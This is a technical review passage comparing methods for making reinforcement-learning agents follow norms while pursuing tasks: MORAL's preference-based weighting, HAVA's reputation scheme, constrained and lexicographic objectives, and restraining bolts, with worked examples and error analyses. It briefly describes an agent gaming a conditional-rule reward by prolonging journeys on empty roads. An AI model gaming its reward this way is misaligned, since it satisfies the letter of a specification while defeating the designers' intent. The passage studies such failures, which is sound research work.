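Pac-Man is a weak test of how much this restriction matters. The norm policy alone scored 93 per cent of the maximum without eating ghosts, so switching could add at most about 100 points. The warehouse would be a harder test, because the norm policy there would neglect the fire and the bandit would have to learn when to switch from rescuing to firefighting, though it could probably do fairly well by completing the rescues first. The restriction would matter more in a task with many partial compromises, like the middle route.

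Switching between policies is less flexible than using a single policy, but it lets the designer know which policy is in control. That tradeoff seems reasonable when the norm applies only at identifiable moments. A single policy has a clear advantage when the task and norm interact at nearly every step, provided the designer can find a workable weight.

### Norms learned from stories

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues also guide single actions in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), but they need no demonstrations of the task or the norm in the agent's environment. They use a text classifier from earlier work, trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic and, without further training, 83 and 85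 per cent accurate on two other collections of text.

Their agents act in worlds described in text. For each available action, the classifier reads a description and gives one score for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable behaviour. In the method they call policy shaping, the agent's network also gives each action a score, and the program changes it before choosing:

new score = old score × (acceptable − unacceptable)

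The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. As printed, the formula works as intended only for positive scores. If the old score is −2, an acceptable action with a difference of +3 has its score lowered to −6, while an unacceptable one with a difference of −3 has its score raised to +6. Training may avoid the problem by keeping the scores positive.

Al Nahian and colleagues compared policy shaping with two agents whose task reward they multiplied by the classifier's output. In one test world, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery, and violence is the quickest way to do it. The agents with modified rewards almost always chose the peaceful route. The agent with policy shaping chose it less consistently, but still more than half the time.

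In another environment, a post-office clerk has to stamp forms, and each time it helps someone, one of the forms may stop earning a reward. The agents with modified rewards hardly ever helped. Al Nahian and colleagues think the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost task reward, but the multiplication may also be a cause, because if helping earns no task reward, multiplying that zero by any score still gives zero. The agent with policy shaping helped far more often, but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score observed. A designer could reduce this loss of task score by scaling down the classifier's output, and the scaling would then work much like λ.

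Stories can cover situations that would be hard to record, but an agent that learns from them depends on how people describe its actions. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowdworkers write three descriptions of each action. In the superhero world, two sets of descriptions led an agent to strongly prefer the peaceful route. With the third set, the classifier misjudged some actions, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions.

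## Choosing the weight between task and norm

In the thesis version of the burning warehouse, the agent did both jobs well only when the weight λ was near 0.2. A designer could not have predicted that value from the facts about workers and fires. If the designer knew the norm's true reward, they could calculate a weight that guarantees compliance, but they have only an estimate of that reward.

The weight is hard to choose because the norm reward has no natural unit. The designer chose the unit of the task reward, 0.1 points for each step on the extinguisher, but Peschl points out that a human can interpret a learned reward only by comparing its values across states and actions. Suppose a designer decides that saving a worker is worth 20 steps of firefighting, or 2.0 task points. To set the weight, they need to know how many points of f a rescue adds. If it adds 2, the right λ is 0.5. If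 it adds 6, the right λ is 0.75. Because AIRL's scale is unstable, the same small set of demonstrations could lead to either value.

The designer cannot easily measure the value of a rescue after each training run, because f spreads the credit for a rescue over the steps leading up to it, and a trajectory with six rescues differs from one with five in many other ways.

### Dividing by the imitator's return

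AIRL trains an imitator alongside f, and Peschl and colleagues use its return as a yardstick:

normalised f(s, a) = f(s, a) / |J|

J is the imitator's expected return when f is the reward. Averaging this return over the imitator's trajectories at the end of AIRL gives an estimate of J without extra training. After the division, an agent that behaves like the expert has a norm return of about 1 or −1.

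If a new run makes f three times as large, J also triples and the normalised reward stays the same. But the division does not correct for a constant shift in f. Suppose the imitator's return is −100 and a rescue adds 2 points, or 0.02 after normalisation. If a classifier that has memorised its data lowers f by 4 at each of the 75 steps, the return falls to −400 and the same 2 points become 0.005. The agent would behave the same under f alone in both cases, but the designer would need a different λ. The method also fails if J is close to zero.

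The thesis doesn't make clear whether the warehouse runs used normalisation. It introduces the step in a later chapter, but its appendix mentions it among the warehouse settings. Either way, someone still has to choose the weight, because normalisation only makes the scale steadier.

### Learning the weight from comparisons

MORAL lets a person set the weight by comparing pairs of the agent's trajectories, without ever seeing a number. With one expert, it works as follows:

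1. Run AIRL on the demonstrations, and keep f.
2. Start with a prior belief about the two weights, w_P for the task and w_f for the norm. The prior treats all pairs of non-negative weights with w_P² + w_f² ≤ 1 as equally likely.
3. Train the agent for a fixed number of steps on the reward w_P·r_P + w_f·f, using the average weights under the current belief.
4. During this training, sample pairs of the agent's trajectories and keep the pair whose comparison should be most informative.
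5. Show that pair to the person and record the answer.
6. Update the belief about the weights, and return to step 3.

The weights need not add up to one, but their ratio gives the usual λ = w_P / (w_P + w_f). Under the prior, both weights average about 0.42, so training starts at λ = 0.5. The overall size of the weights represents how consistently the person answers, since smaller weights make the predicted answers closer to a coin toss.

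The update needs a model of how people answer. Peschl and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(w·R(A)) / (exp(w·R(A)) + exp(w·R(B)))

R(A) contains the task return and the norm return of trajectory A, and w·R(A) is their weighted sum. The formula has the same form as the one for the corridor with two routes. The person usually picks the trajectory with the higher weighted sum, but makes more mistakes when the two sums are close. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in each pair of weights is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the person's answer under those weights.

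### One update by hand

Suppose there are only two candidate pairs of weights, written as (task, norm), and both are equally likely at first. The person prefers a trajectory with a task return of 1 and a norm return of 3 to one with a task return of 3 and a norm return of 1.

| Weights | Weighted sum for (1, 3) | Weighted sum for (3, 1) | Probability of this answer | Belief before | Belief after |
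|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The average task weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.34, and the agent continues training at this new value.

Multiplying all the returns by ten leaves the person's choice the same but widens the gap between the weighted sums from 1.2 to 12. Belief in the second candidate then rises above 0.9999 after a single answer, which practically settles the question. If that answer was a mistake, the person would need to give ten contrary answers about pairs that differ a tenth as much to bring the belief back to even. The scale of f therefore still matters when a person sets the weight. The method can still find the right ratio with a badly scaled reward, but early answers shift the belief far too much.

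There are infinitely many candidate weights, so the program estimates the average by a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights. Peschl warns that once the program assigns a low enough probability to a region of weights, the walk stops visiting it, so the program ignores those weights from then on. A designer can reduce this risk by multiplying all the rewards by a constant below one, but then needs more answers to reach the same confidence. Peschl and colleagues did not find this necessary.

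The program also replaces Bradley-Terry with a simpler formula, min(1, exp(w·R(A) − w·R(B))), which makes it easy to find a good starting point for the walk. The formula gives a score of 1 to every pair of weights that agrees with the answer, however narrowly. In the example above, the two candidates score 0.30 and 1, so the belief in the second still rises to 0.77.

### Which pair to show

A person's time is limited, so MORAL selects questions that are likely to change its estimate. For each sampled pair, it calculates the expected amount of belief removed if the person prefers A, and the amount if the person prefers B. The pair's score is the smaller of the two, and the pair with the highest score becomes the next question. This rule, called volume removal, comes from earlier research on teaching robots.

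Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two amounts always add up to one, so no pair can score above one half. A pair reaches that maximum whenever the current belief predicts an even chance of either answer. The pair in the worked example does so because one candidate gives the person's answer a probability of 0.23 and the other 0.77. Two identical trajectories also reach it, because both candidates predict 0.5, even though the answer would reveal nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that the rule has this flaw in general and argues that it works in practice only because programs usually fail to find its true optimum. Even when the two trajectories differ, they are often almost equally good, so a person finds it hard to choose between them.

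The paper instead proposes choosing questions by information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In the worked example, the pair with different returns has an information gain of 0.22 bits, and the identical pair has none. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules in simulations and with users, who answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Volume removal produced several questions whose options the users could not tell apart. Information gain led to faster learning and, in the simulations, fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

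This problem may be less severe for MORAL in practice than in theory. Its simpler formula gives a pair of identical trajectories a volume removal of zero, so a program that also uses that formula to choose questions would avoid such pairs. MORAL also searches only among trajectories that the agent produces. With 25 questions spread over 6 million steps, it has roughly 270 random pairs to choose from for each question.

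The questions are drawn from the agent's own experience, so if the agent never goes near the extinguisher, no pair can show how much the person cares about the fire, and the weights may end up being a poor compromise. Peschl suggests adding a separate exploration policy to produce informative pairs. He did not need one in his small, crowded grids, where an entropy bonus kept the agent's behaviour varied enough.

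### The warehouse with 25 answers

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in the warehouse with 50 demonstrations. A program answered the 25 questions by always choosing the trajectory with more workers saved or, if the numbers were equal, the one with more time on the extinguisher.

The agent first learned to save workers and then gradually spent more time on the fire, because the program compared time on the extinguisher only when the rescues were equal.

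They compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Like MORAL, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, but it trains a neural network to learn the whole reward from comparisons. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | MORAL | Preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Workers saved, out of 6 | 5.76 (0.13) | 5.62 (0.17) |
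| Steps on the extinguisher, out of 75 | 40.08 (2.9) | 12.32 (3.0) |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | none |
| Received the task reward | yes | no |

The agents saved almost the same number of workers, but the one trained on preferences alone spent less than a third as long on the fire. Peschl suspects that this agent's single network forgot what it had learned about the extinguisher as it learned to value rescues.

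This does not show that MORAL learns more from each comparison. MORAL received the exact task reward and 3,750 steps of expert behaviour, so it needed the comparisons only to set the balance between two known rewards. The rival had to learn from comparisons alone that the extinguisher mattered. Peschl acknowledges both advantages but thinks they don't fully explain why the rival did poorly even after its training converged. A more closely matched test would give the rival the task reward too, though he expects this to be difficult because the scale of the rival's learned reward keeps changing.

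The rival method also used a higher entropy weight, 1 against 0.25 for MORAL, because it needed more exploration. This may have affected the result, since a larger entropy bonus can draw an agent away from the corner. But the learned reward has its own scale, so it is hard to say how much this reduced the time spent on the extinguisher. Peschl also left out part of the original method, a group of networks whose disagreement helps to choose the questions.

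MORAL improves most clearly on a manual search for λ. In the warehouse, it takes about 9 million steps, including AIRL, which is a seventh of what trying ten weights requires. The table of results in both publications lists 3 million steps for the second stage, but the text and settings give 6 million. The designer gets one agent instead of ten and does not have to repeat the search by hand when the scale of f changes.

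However, the agent's behaviour depends on the number of answers. With 5 answers, it mostly pursued rescues. With 10, it consistently saved everyone but spent noticeably less time on the fire than with 25. The useful range of λ is so narrow that a rough estimate of the weight is not enough. In a later experiment with two norm rewards, Peschl found that small differences in the average weights could produce substantially different behaviour.

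### Random questions and careless answers

To test whether the choice of questions matters, Peschl trained agents with randomly chosen pairs. In the warehouse this made little difference. When he multiplied the task reward by ten, agents with random questions did worse than those with selected ones, but results with selected questions varied much more between runs. Random selection can repeat nearly the same pair several times early on, and when returns are large, each repetition makes the belief far too confident.

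How the questions were chosen mattered more in Delivery, a larger grid with three explicit goals. There the researchers fixed a desired ratio between the goals and used the KL divergence to measure how far the agent's results departed from it. With more than 10 questions, selected questions led to less than half the deviation of random ones on average. Random questions also stopped helping after a while, and 50 of them gave a slightly worse result than 25. Peschl and colleagues think this happened because the agent's trajectories become more alike as it settles on a strategy, so random pairs of them provide less and less information.

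With very few questions, random selection did better. Peschl's explanation is that each selected question rules out a large part of the possible weights, which can temporarily push the average away from the right answer. If the right weights are equal, for example, the first few answers may rule out weights on one side before the other.

The researchers also replaced some of the program's answers with random choices. In the warehouse, with 25 questions, average performance did not change significantly even when 30 per cent of the answers were random, although results varied more between runs. In Delivery, with 50 questions, the deviation rose sharply at 10 per cent random answers and more slowly after that. At 30 per cent, selected questions still gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

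These tests are milder than they sound, because a random choice between two trajectories is right half the time. If 30 per cent of the answers are random, only about 15 per cent are wrong. People's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Someone who finds rescues more striking than firefighting may keep overlooking the time spent on the extinguisher. MORAL would treat this as a real preference and grow more confident in the wrong weight. Peschl expects that the synthetic answers made his results look better, and calls for tests with people. A person would also have to wait through about 240,000 training steps between questions.

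### Reputation instead of a weight

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, multiply the task reward by a number that depends on the agent's record of compliance, which they call its reputation. Because their method has no norm reward to add to the task reward, it does not have to put two rewards on the same scale.

HAVA uses two sets of norms. The mandatory ones, such as speed limits, are rules written by people. If the agent chooses an action they forbid, the program carries out the nearest permitted one instead. The social norms come from a model trained on recorded behaviour, which gives a set or range of acceptable actions in each state. The agent can break these norms, but doing so lowers its reputation.

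Call the reputation ρ, with a value between 0 and 1. At each step, the program measures the distance d between the agent's chosen action and the nearest acceptable one, and calculates

alignment = max((τ − d) / τ, 0)

where τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. It does this for both sets of norms and takes the lower score. The reputation then becomes

new ρ = min(ρ + α·(exp(ρ) − 1) + 0.001, alignment)

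A violation lowers the reputation at once, but good behaviour restores it gradually, at a speed set by α. With α = 10, a reputation that has fallen to 0 rises to 0.001, 0.012, 0.13 and then 1 over four good actions. With α = 0.1, recovery takes 45 actions.

Finally, the program multiplies a positive task reward by the agent's reputation ρ and a negative one by 2 − ρ. An agent with ρ = 0 therefore receives no reward for success and double the penalty for every negative reward. The agent also receives ρ as part of the state, so it can take its reputation into account when planning.

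Varys and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 49 cells, where the social norm is to stay off the lawn. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 100. The table gives the discounted return of three routes.

| α | Steps to recover | Worst offender | Milder offender | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
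| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

At α = 10, the worst offender regains its reputation just before it reaches the goal and collects all 100 points. At α = 5, it arrives with a reputation of 0.26 and collects about a quarter of them. The route around the lawn becomes best at α = 1.2.

Lowering α further does not affect the return of an agent that never breaks a norm. A designer can therefore start with a high value and lower it until the agent complies, without worrying about going too far. This is easier than searching for λ, which can be too high or too low. In practice, though, a learned model of the norms will sometimes misclassify good behaviour as a violation, and each such error reduces the agent's return more when α is low.

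HAVA also solves part of the scale problem. Multiplying the task reward by ten multiplies every return by ten, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the method still depends on whether rewards are positive or negative. If a task's only reward is a penalty for each step, the worst possible reputation doubles that penalty, so a shortcut that more than halves the number of steps still gives a higher return, however low α is.

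Varys and colleagues then trained an agent to drive across a junction in a traffic simulator. The rules covered the speed limit and right of way, and the social norms came from simulated human drivers. With τ set to 1 km/h, a larger departure from the drivers' range of speeds reduced the reputation to zero. The human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With α at 10 or 0.5, the agent crossed too fast, in about 200 steps. With α at 0.1, it averaged 225 steps, and its speeds were on average 0.8 km/h outside the human range.

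A statistical test found no significant difference between this agent's driving and the human data (p = 0.42), which is consistent with similar behaviour but does not prove it. An agent with only the written rules crossed the junction in about 150 steps by accelerating aggressively. An agent with only the learned norms took about 160 steps and did not stop for other traffic.

The designer still has to choose α and τ by hand, but these have units that people understand, namely the number of good actions needed to recover and a distance in km/h. The drawback is that HAVA treats every recorded behaviour as acceptable if it breaks no written rule, so if some of the recorded drivers drive rudely but legally, the agent may too. For the warehouse, the designer would also need a model of which actions are acceptable in each state, which is harder to learn when workers can be anywhere than when a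 car only has to choose its speed.

### Choosing among finished policies

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward from each of several teachers' comparisons, then trains a set of policies that weight those rewards differently, instead of looking for a single weight. Each user picks the policy they like best. Because users can judge finished behaviour, the units of the learned rewards matter less. This method again requires training many agents, but the policies share their recorded experience, so each one needs less new experience.

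LEMUR needs neither demonstrations nor a task reward. On simulated control tasks, including a robot arm that closes a drawer, it performed closer than rival methods to an agent with access to the true rewards. However, the main version requires teachers to judge each pair under slightly different priorities, which a person would find strange, though a program can do it easily. Adikari and colleagues report that the method still finds good compromises without this step.

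Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn weights for groups of people. They ask each person which trajectory better serves each value, such as safety, and use the answers to learn the rewards. They also ask which trajectory the person prefers overall, and use those answers to learn the weights. The method groups people with similar priorities and trains a policy for each group. It assumes that people largely agree on what each value means, even if they disagree about its importance.

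They avoid learning rewards from demonstrations because such rewards may separate the best behaviour from everything else without ranking the rest correctly. This is a concern for MORAL because its questions mostly compare imperfect trajectories. Suppose the person prefers four rescues to three, but f wrongly scores the trajectory with three rescues higher. The update would then lower the weight on the norm, even though the person chose the trajectory that follows it better.

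## Weights, limits and strict priorities

With a weighted sum, enough task reward makes up for any breach of the norm. Peschl gives the example of an agent that must get past a wall without bumping into it too often. If each bump subtracts points, the agent will still bump into the wall whenever this gets it to the goal soon enough to make up for the lost points. To rule this out, a designer can set a limit on violations or give the norm strict priority over the task.

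### Three ways to choose a policy

Write J_P(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, J_N(π) for its expected norm return and J_C(π) for its expected number of violations. The rules for choosing a policy are then:

- Weighted sum: choose the policy with the highest λ·J_P(π) + (1 − λ)·J_N(π).
- Limit: consider only policies with J_C(π) ≤ d, and choose the one with the highest J_P(π).
- Strict priority: find all the policies with the highest J_N(π), and among these choose the one with the highest J_P(π).

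A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit d on the expected number of violations. Peschl notes that violations don't matter when their expected number is below d, but no amount of task reward can justify going above it. A strict priority is also called a lexicographic ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

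Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that constrained decision processes cannot express the ordering they want, while Peschl finds an implicit ordering in them. With one norm and one task, the two views are easy to reconcile, because a limit set at the lowest achievable number of violations gives the same policy as a strict priority. However, the designer has to find that number first.

### What a weighted sum can miss

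Suppose an agent has only three policies, with these expected returns:

| Policy | Task return | Norm return |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 | 0 |
| Norm only | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

The compromise has a weighted sum of 4 at every λ. The other two policies have sums of 10λ and 10(1 − λ), and the larger of these is always at least 5, so no weight selects the compromise, even though neither of the other policies has both a higher task return and a higher norm return. A designer who requires a norm return of at least 4 gets the compromise, because it has the higher task return of the two policies that qualify. A strict priority for the norm selects the norm-only policy.

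The compromise is on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. The convex coverage set, as Peschl calls it, is the part of the front that can be reached by maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives. He proves that if this set covers the whole front, then for every achievable limit there is a weight at which a policy that is best under the limit also maximizes the sum. If the front has a dent, as in the table, the best policy under a limit may be one that no weight can produce.

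However, the dent disappears if the agent can choose between policies at random. An agent that follows the task-only policy in 60 per cent of episodes and the norm-only policy in the rest has average returns of (6, 4), which beats the compromise on the task and equals it on the norm. Mixing policies in this way fills in any dent in the front, so the gap exists only if policies must be deterministic or if someone judges each episode separately. Peschl's agents choose their actions at random and he compares average returns, so in principle the problem should not arise for them.

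A weighted sum still gives the designer little control over the mix. At λ = 0.5, the two extreme policies and every mix of them have a sum of 5, so training could end with any of them. At any other weight, one extreme is best. Similarly, the Pac-Man agent went from eating almost no ghosts to eating many when λ rose from 0.78 to 0.785. A designer who wants something in between could ask for it more directly by setting a limit of one ghost per game.

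The mix also shows that a policy can meet a limit on average and still do badly in some episodes. It meets the required average norm return of 4, but the norm return is zero in 60 per cent of episodes. Similarly, Pac-Man could meet a limit of one ghost per game by eating all four ghosts in every fourth game. A warehouse agent that has to save five workers on average could save all six in five fires out of six and let all six die in the other. If violations can't be negative, a limit of zero avoids this, because the average is zero only if practically every episode is free of violations. With any higher limit, a designer who cares about each episode has to restrict the chance of a bad episode as well as the average.

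### Peschl's argument against learned limits

Peschl has a different objection to limits, for cases where the agent has only noisy estimates of the costs. In his earlier example, the safe option has a cost of 0, the riskier one has a cost of 1, and the true limit is 0.5, so the agent should choose the safe option. The errors in the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the designer sets a limit d on the estimated costs.

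The agent takes the riskier option if its estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise it takes the safe option, provided that the estimated cost of that option is within the limit. The chance that it correctly takes the safe option is

P(safe) = Φ((1 − d) / σ) × Φ(d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The first factor is the chance that the riskier option looks too costly, and the second is the chance that the safe option looks acceptable. Raising d increases the second factor but reduces the first, and the best value is 0.5. Small errors do little harm at that limit, since the agent is right about 96 per cent of the time if σ is 0.25, but this falls to the 71 and 48 per cent mentioned earlier if σ is 0.5 or 1.

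Errors accumulate over longer tasks. Peschl gives the variance of the total error as σ²/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount, but for independent errors it should be σ²/(1 − γ²), because the error at step t is multiplied by γᵗ and its variance by γ²ᵗ. At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is therefore about 7σ instead of 10σ. The correction does not affect the example, which lasts one step. The errors may not be independent, since a trained network makes the same error every time the agent returns to a state. If the agent stayed in one state, the standard deviation would approach 100σ.

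### Whether noise harms a weighted sum as much

Peschl concludes that weighing objectives against each other is a better framework for norms that are soft or may conflict. But the same errors also affect a weighted sum, which he does not test in this example. Let k be the difference in cost that the riskier option's extra reward makes up for, at the chosen weight. The agent takes the safe option if the estimated difference in cost is larger than k, which has the probability

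P(safe) = Φ((1 − k) / (σ√2))

The factor √2 appears because the difference contains both errors. With k = 0.5, the extra reward makes up for half the true difference. A strict priority ignores the reward and takes the option with the lower estimated cost, so it corresponds to k = 0.

| Size of the errors, σ | Limit of 0.5 | Weighted sum, k = 0.5 | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 92% | nearly 100% |
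| 0.5 | 71% | 76% | 92% |
| 1 | 48% | 64% | 76% |

The weighted sum does worse than the limit when the errors are small and better when they are large. Its advantage with large errors comes from cases where both options' estimated costs exceed the limit, so an agent with a limit does nothing. This happens 21 per cent of the time at σ = 1, and Peschl counts it as a failure. The agent with a limit takes the riskier option 31 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the weighted sum, so the limit is safer if doing nothing is harmless. If the agent instead takes the option with the lower estimated cost whenever both exceed the limit, it is right about 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the weighted sum.

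Strict priority does best here only because the cautious option is right. If the true limit were 2, the riskier option would be right, and at σ = 1 an agent with a strict priority would choose it only 24 per cent of the time.

Random errors are therefore a weak reason to prefer a weighted sum. A better reason is that AIRL's rewards contain an undetermined constant. When all episodes have the same length, this constant does not affect how a weighted sum ranks the policies, but it shifts every norm return, so a limit on the norm return could be far too strict or too loose.

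### A weight large enough to guarantee the norm

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the norm to have strict priority, but they train the agent on a weighted sum so that they can use ordinary algorithms. This works because a strict priority selects a policy at one end of the Pareto front. In the table of three policies, any λ below 0.5 selects the norm-only policy.

They fix the weight on the task at 1 and look for a weight w on the norm. For every rival policy that earns more task reward, w has to exceed

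(task return that the rival gains) / (norm return that the rival loses)

With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so these ratios have a maximum and any w above it is enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists as long as at least one policy follows the norm completely.

Their example is a small game in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 everywhere else. The designers write the norm reward by hand, giving −1 for hitting the pedestrian and +1 for using the bin.

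The method has three steps:

1. Compute all the policies that are best for some positive weight.
2. Take the policy with the highest norm return and the one with the second highest.
3. Find the w at which their weighted sums are equal, and choose a slightly larger one.

| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless of others | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
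| Never throws it at the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies have equal sums when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, equivalent to λ ≈ 0.12, and the agent learned to use the bin. (They later print the weight as 0.71 and the norm return as 2.4, evidently misprints for 7.1 and 0.24. At 0.71, the best policy would be to throw the rubbish aside.) The guarantee greatly reduces the task return, from 4.67 to 0.59.

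The method extends to several values ranked by priority. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) find the weights with linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. They apply it to an autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The behaviour the vehicle learns depends on how the designer ranks these values.

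### Training in order of priority

A program can also apply a strict priority without computing a weight. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier design by Emery Neufeld in which the agent learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations to expect from each action. The agent first discards actions with relatively many expected violations, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

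In the corridor, suppose the agent has these estimates:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected task return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through the bystander | 1.00 | 10 |
| Go around | 0.02 | 9 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 2 |

Going around and waiting are both harmless, and the difference of 0.01 is an error in the estimates, but an exact comparison would make the agent wait forever. The design therefore treats estimates within 0.05 of each other as equal, so the agent goes around.

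*Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023), a master's thesis at TU Wien, extended this approach to deep reinforcement learning. A separate program reasons about obligations and permissions, and penalises the agent for breaking written norms. The agent learns to prioritise minimising these penalties over its other objectives. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the agents kept the norms and won most of their games, but they did not do as well in a more complex version.

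### Ordered normative restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, gives an agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule written in formal logic. This works badly for conditional norms. *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (AIhub, 2025), the researchers' own account, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, a car satisfies this rule whenever no pedestrians are present, so it can collect rewards by prolonging its journey along empty roads. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance.

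The designer still had to find the penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), replaced this with a ranking of the norms. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer writes each norm as a formula that describes its violation, and ranks the norms.
2. The program turns each formula into a small state machine that tracks whether the norm applies and whether the agent has broken it. The agent sees this as part of its state.
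3. The program computes the policies that are best for some set of weights, and finds the one that follows the ranking.
4. Linear programming finds the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others.
5. The agent trains on the task reward minus these penalties.

The state machines can represent norms that depend on what happened earlier, such as a duty to return a borrowed tool, and norms that apply only after the agent has broken another one. The proof guarantees that any optimal policy for the computed penalties follows the ranking, but not that training will find an optimal policy.

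The test world is a map on which a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. In one experiment, the merchant has to reach the market by sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid areas with bandits. The only way to the market leads through one such area. With only the norm against bandit areas, the merchant circled near home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable area but stayed out of another, even though crossing that one would have brought in more resources.

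The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm had the larger penalty. This is probably because the task reward for selling goods already favours going to the market. A designer who set the penalties by importance alone could easily get them wrong.

In another experiment, Neufeld and colleagues banned cutting wood but allowed it after 15 steps if the merchant had no wood. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second and then stopped cutting. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, so the designer can suspend a norm without repeating the most demanding computation.

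That computation limits the method to small worlds. For two norms on this map, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states.

### When a strict priority is too strict

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out a more basic problem. If a self-driving car gives strict priority to avoiding collisions, it never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk, however small, and staying there carries none. A weight large enough to guarantee the norm has the same effect. If a trip is worth 1 point and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, that weight has to exceed one million.

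They therefore soften the ranking. They score each trained agent by adding its task performance to its compliance with each norm, with each norm's compliance multiplied by bʳ, where r is the norm's rank. A large enough b reproduces a strict priority. With a smaller b, a big improvement on a lower norm can make up for a slight loss on a higher one. The program tries many combinations of penalties, trains agents on each and keeps the combination with the best score.

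The test used a version of Pac-Man with a maximum score of 1,795, or 995 without eating ghosts. With a norm against eating ghosts, agents trained with PPO ate about 0.005 ghosts per game and scored 839 on average. Agents trained without the norm ate 3.6 ghosts per game.

They then added a conflicting, higher-ranked norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. Eating exactly one ghost best satisfies the ranking. PPO agents ate 1.03 ghosts on average and missed the deadline in under 4 per cent of games. Agents trained with deep Q-networks, another common algorithm, missed it in 41 per cent and won only 18 per cent of their games. So the training algorithm can matter as much as the penalties.

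In a variant where Pac-Man may eat one of the two ghosts, a larger b improved compliance with the top norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10. The softened ranking works better, but the designer again has to choose a number. The search also takes up to about 2,500 hours of processor time, because it trains five agents for each of 100 combinations and the longest training runs take about five hours each on one core.

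### Written norms and learned norms

Rodriguez-Soto, Schiehl, Neufeld and their colleagues all start from norms that a person has written down. Most violations in their experiments are yes-or-no events that a program can count. Many policies can therefore tie at zero violations, and the task reward is used to choose between them.

A norm reward learned with AIRL gives a real number at every step, so two policies hardly ever tie exactly. After the last rescue in the warehouse, the expert moves at random, so f should be the same for all nine actions. If an error made f 0.001 higher for leaving the extinguisher than for staying, the agent would leave under a strict priority, however much task reward it gave up. A tolerance can prevent this, but the designer would have to choose it in the arbitrary units of f.

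Guaranteed weights have the same difficulty. In the rubbish game, the best policy's norm return is 0.12 higher than the second best's. If a learned reward overestimated the second-best policy's norm return by 0.06, the required weight would double from 7 to 14. If it overestimated that return by more than 0.12, no weight would make the agent take the rubbish to the bin.

The table shows how errors in a learned norm reward affect each structure, assuming that all episodes have the same length and that the limit applies to the norm return.

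| Error in f | Weighted sum | Limit | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant added at every step | No effect | Limit has to move | No effect |
| All values doubled | λ has to change | Limit has to double | No effect |
| Small random errors | Matter when two policies have similar sums | Matter for policies near the limit | Decide between policies that should tie |

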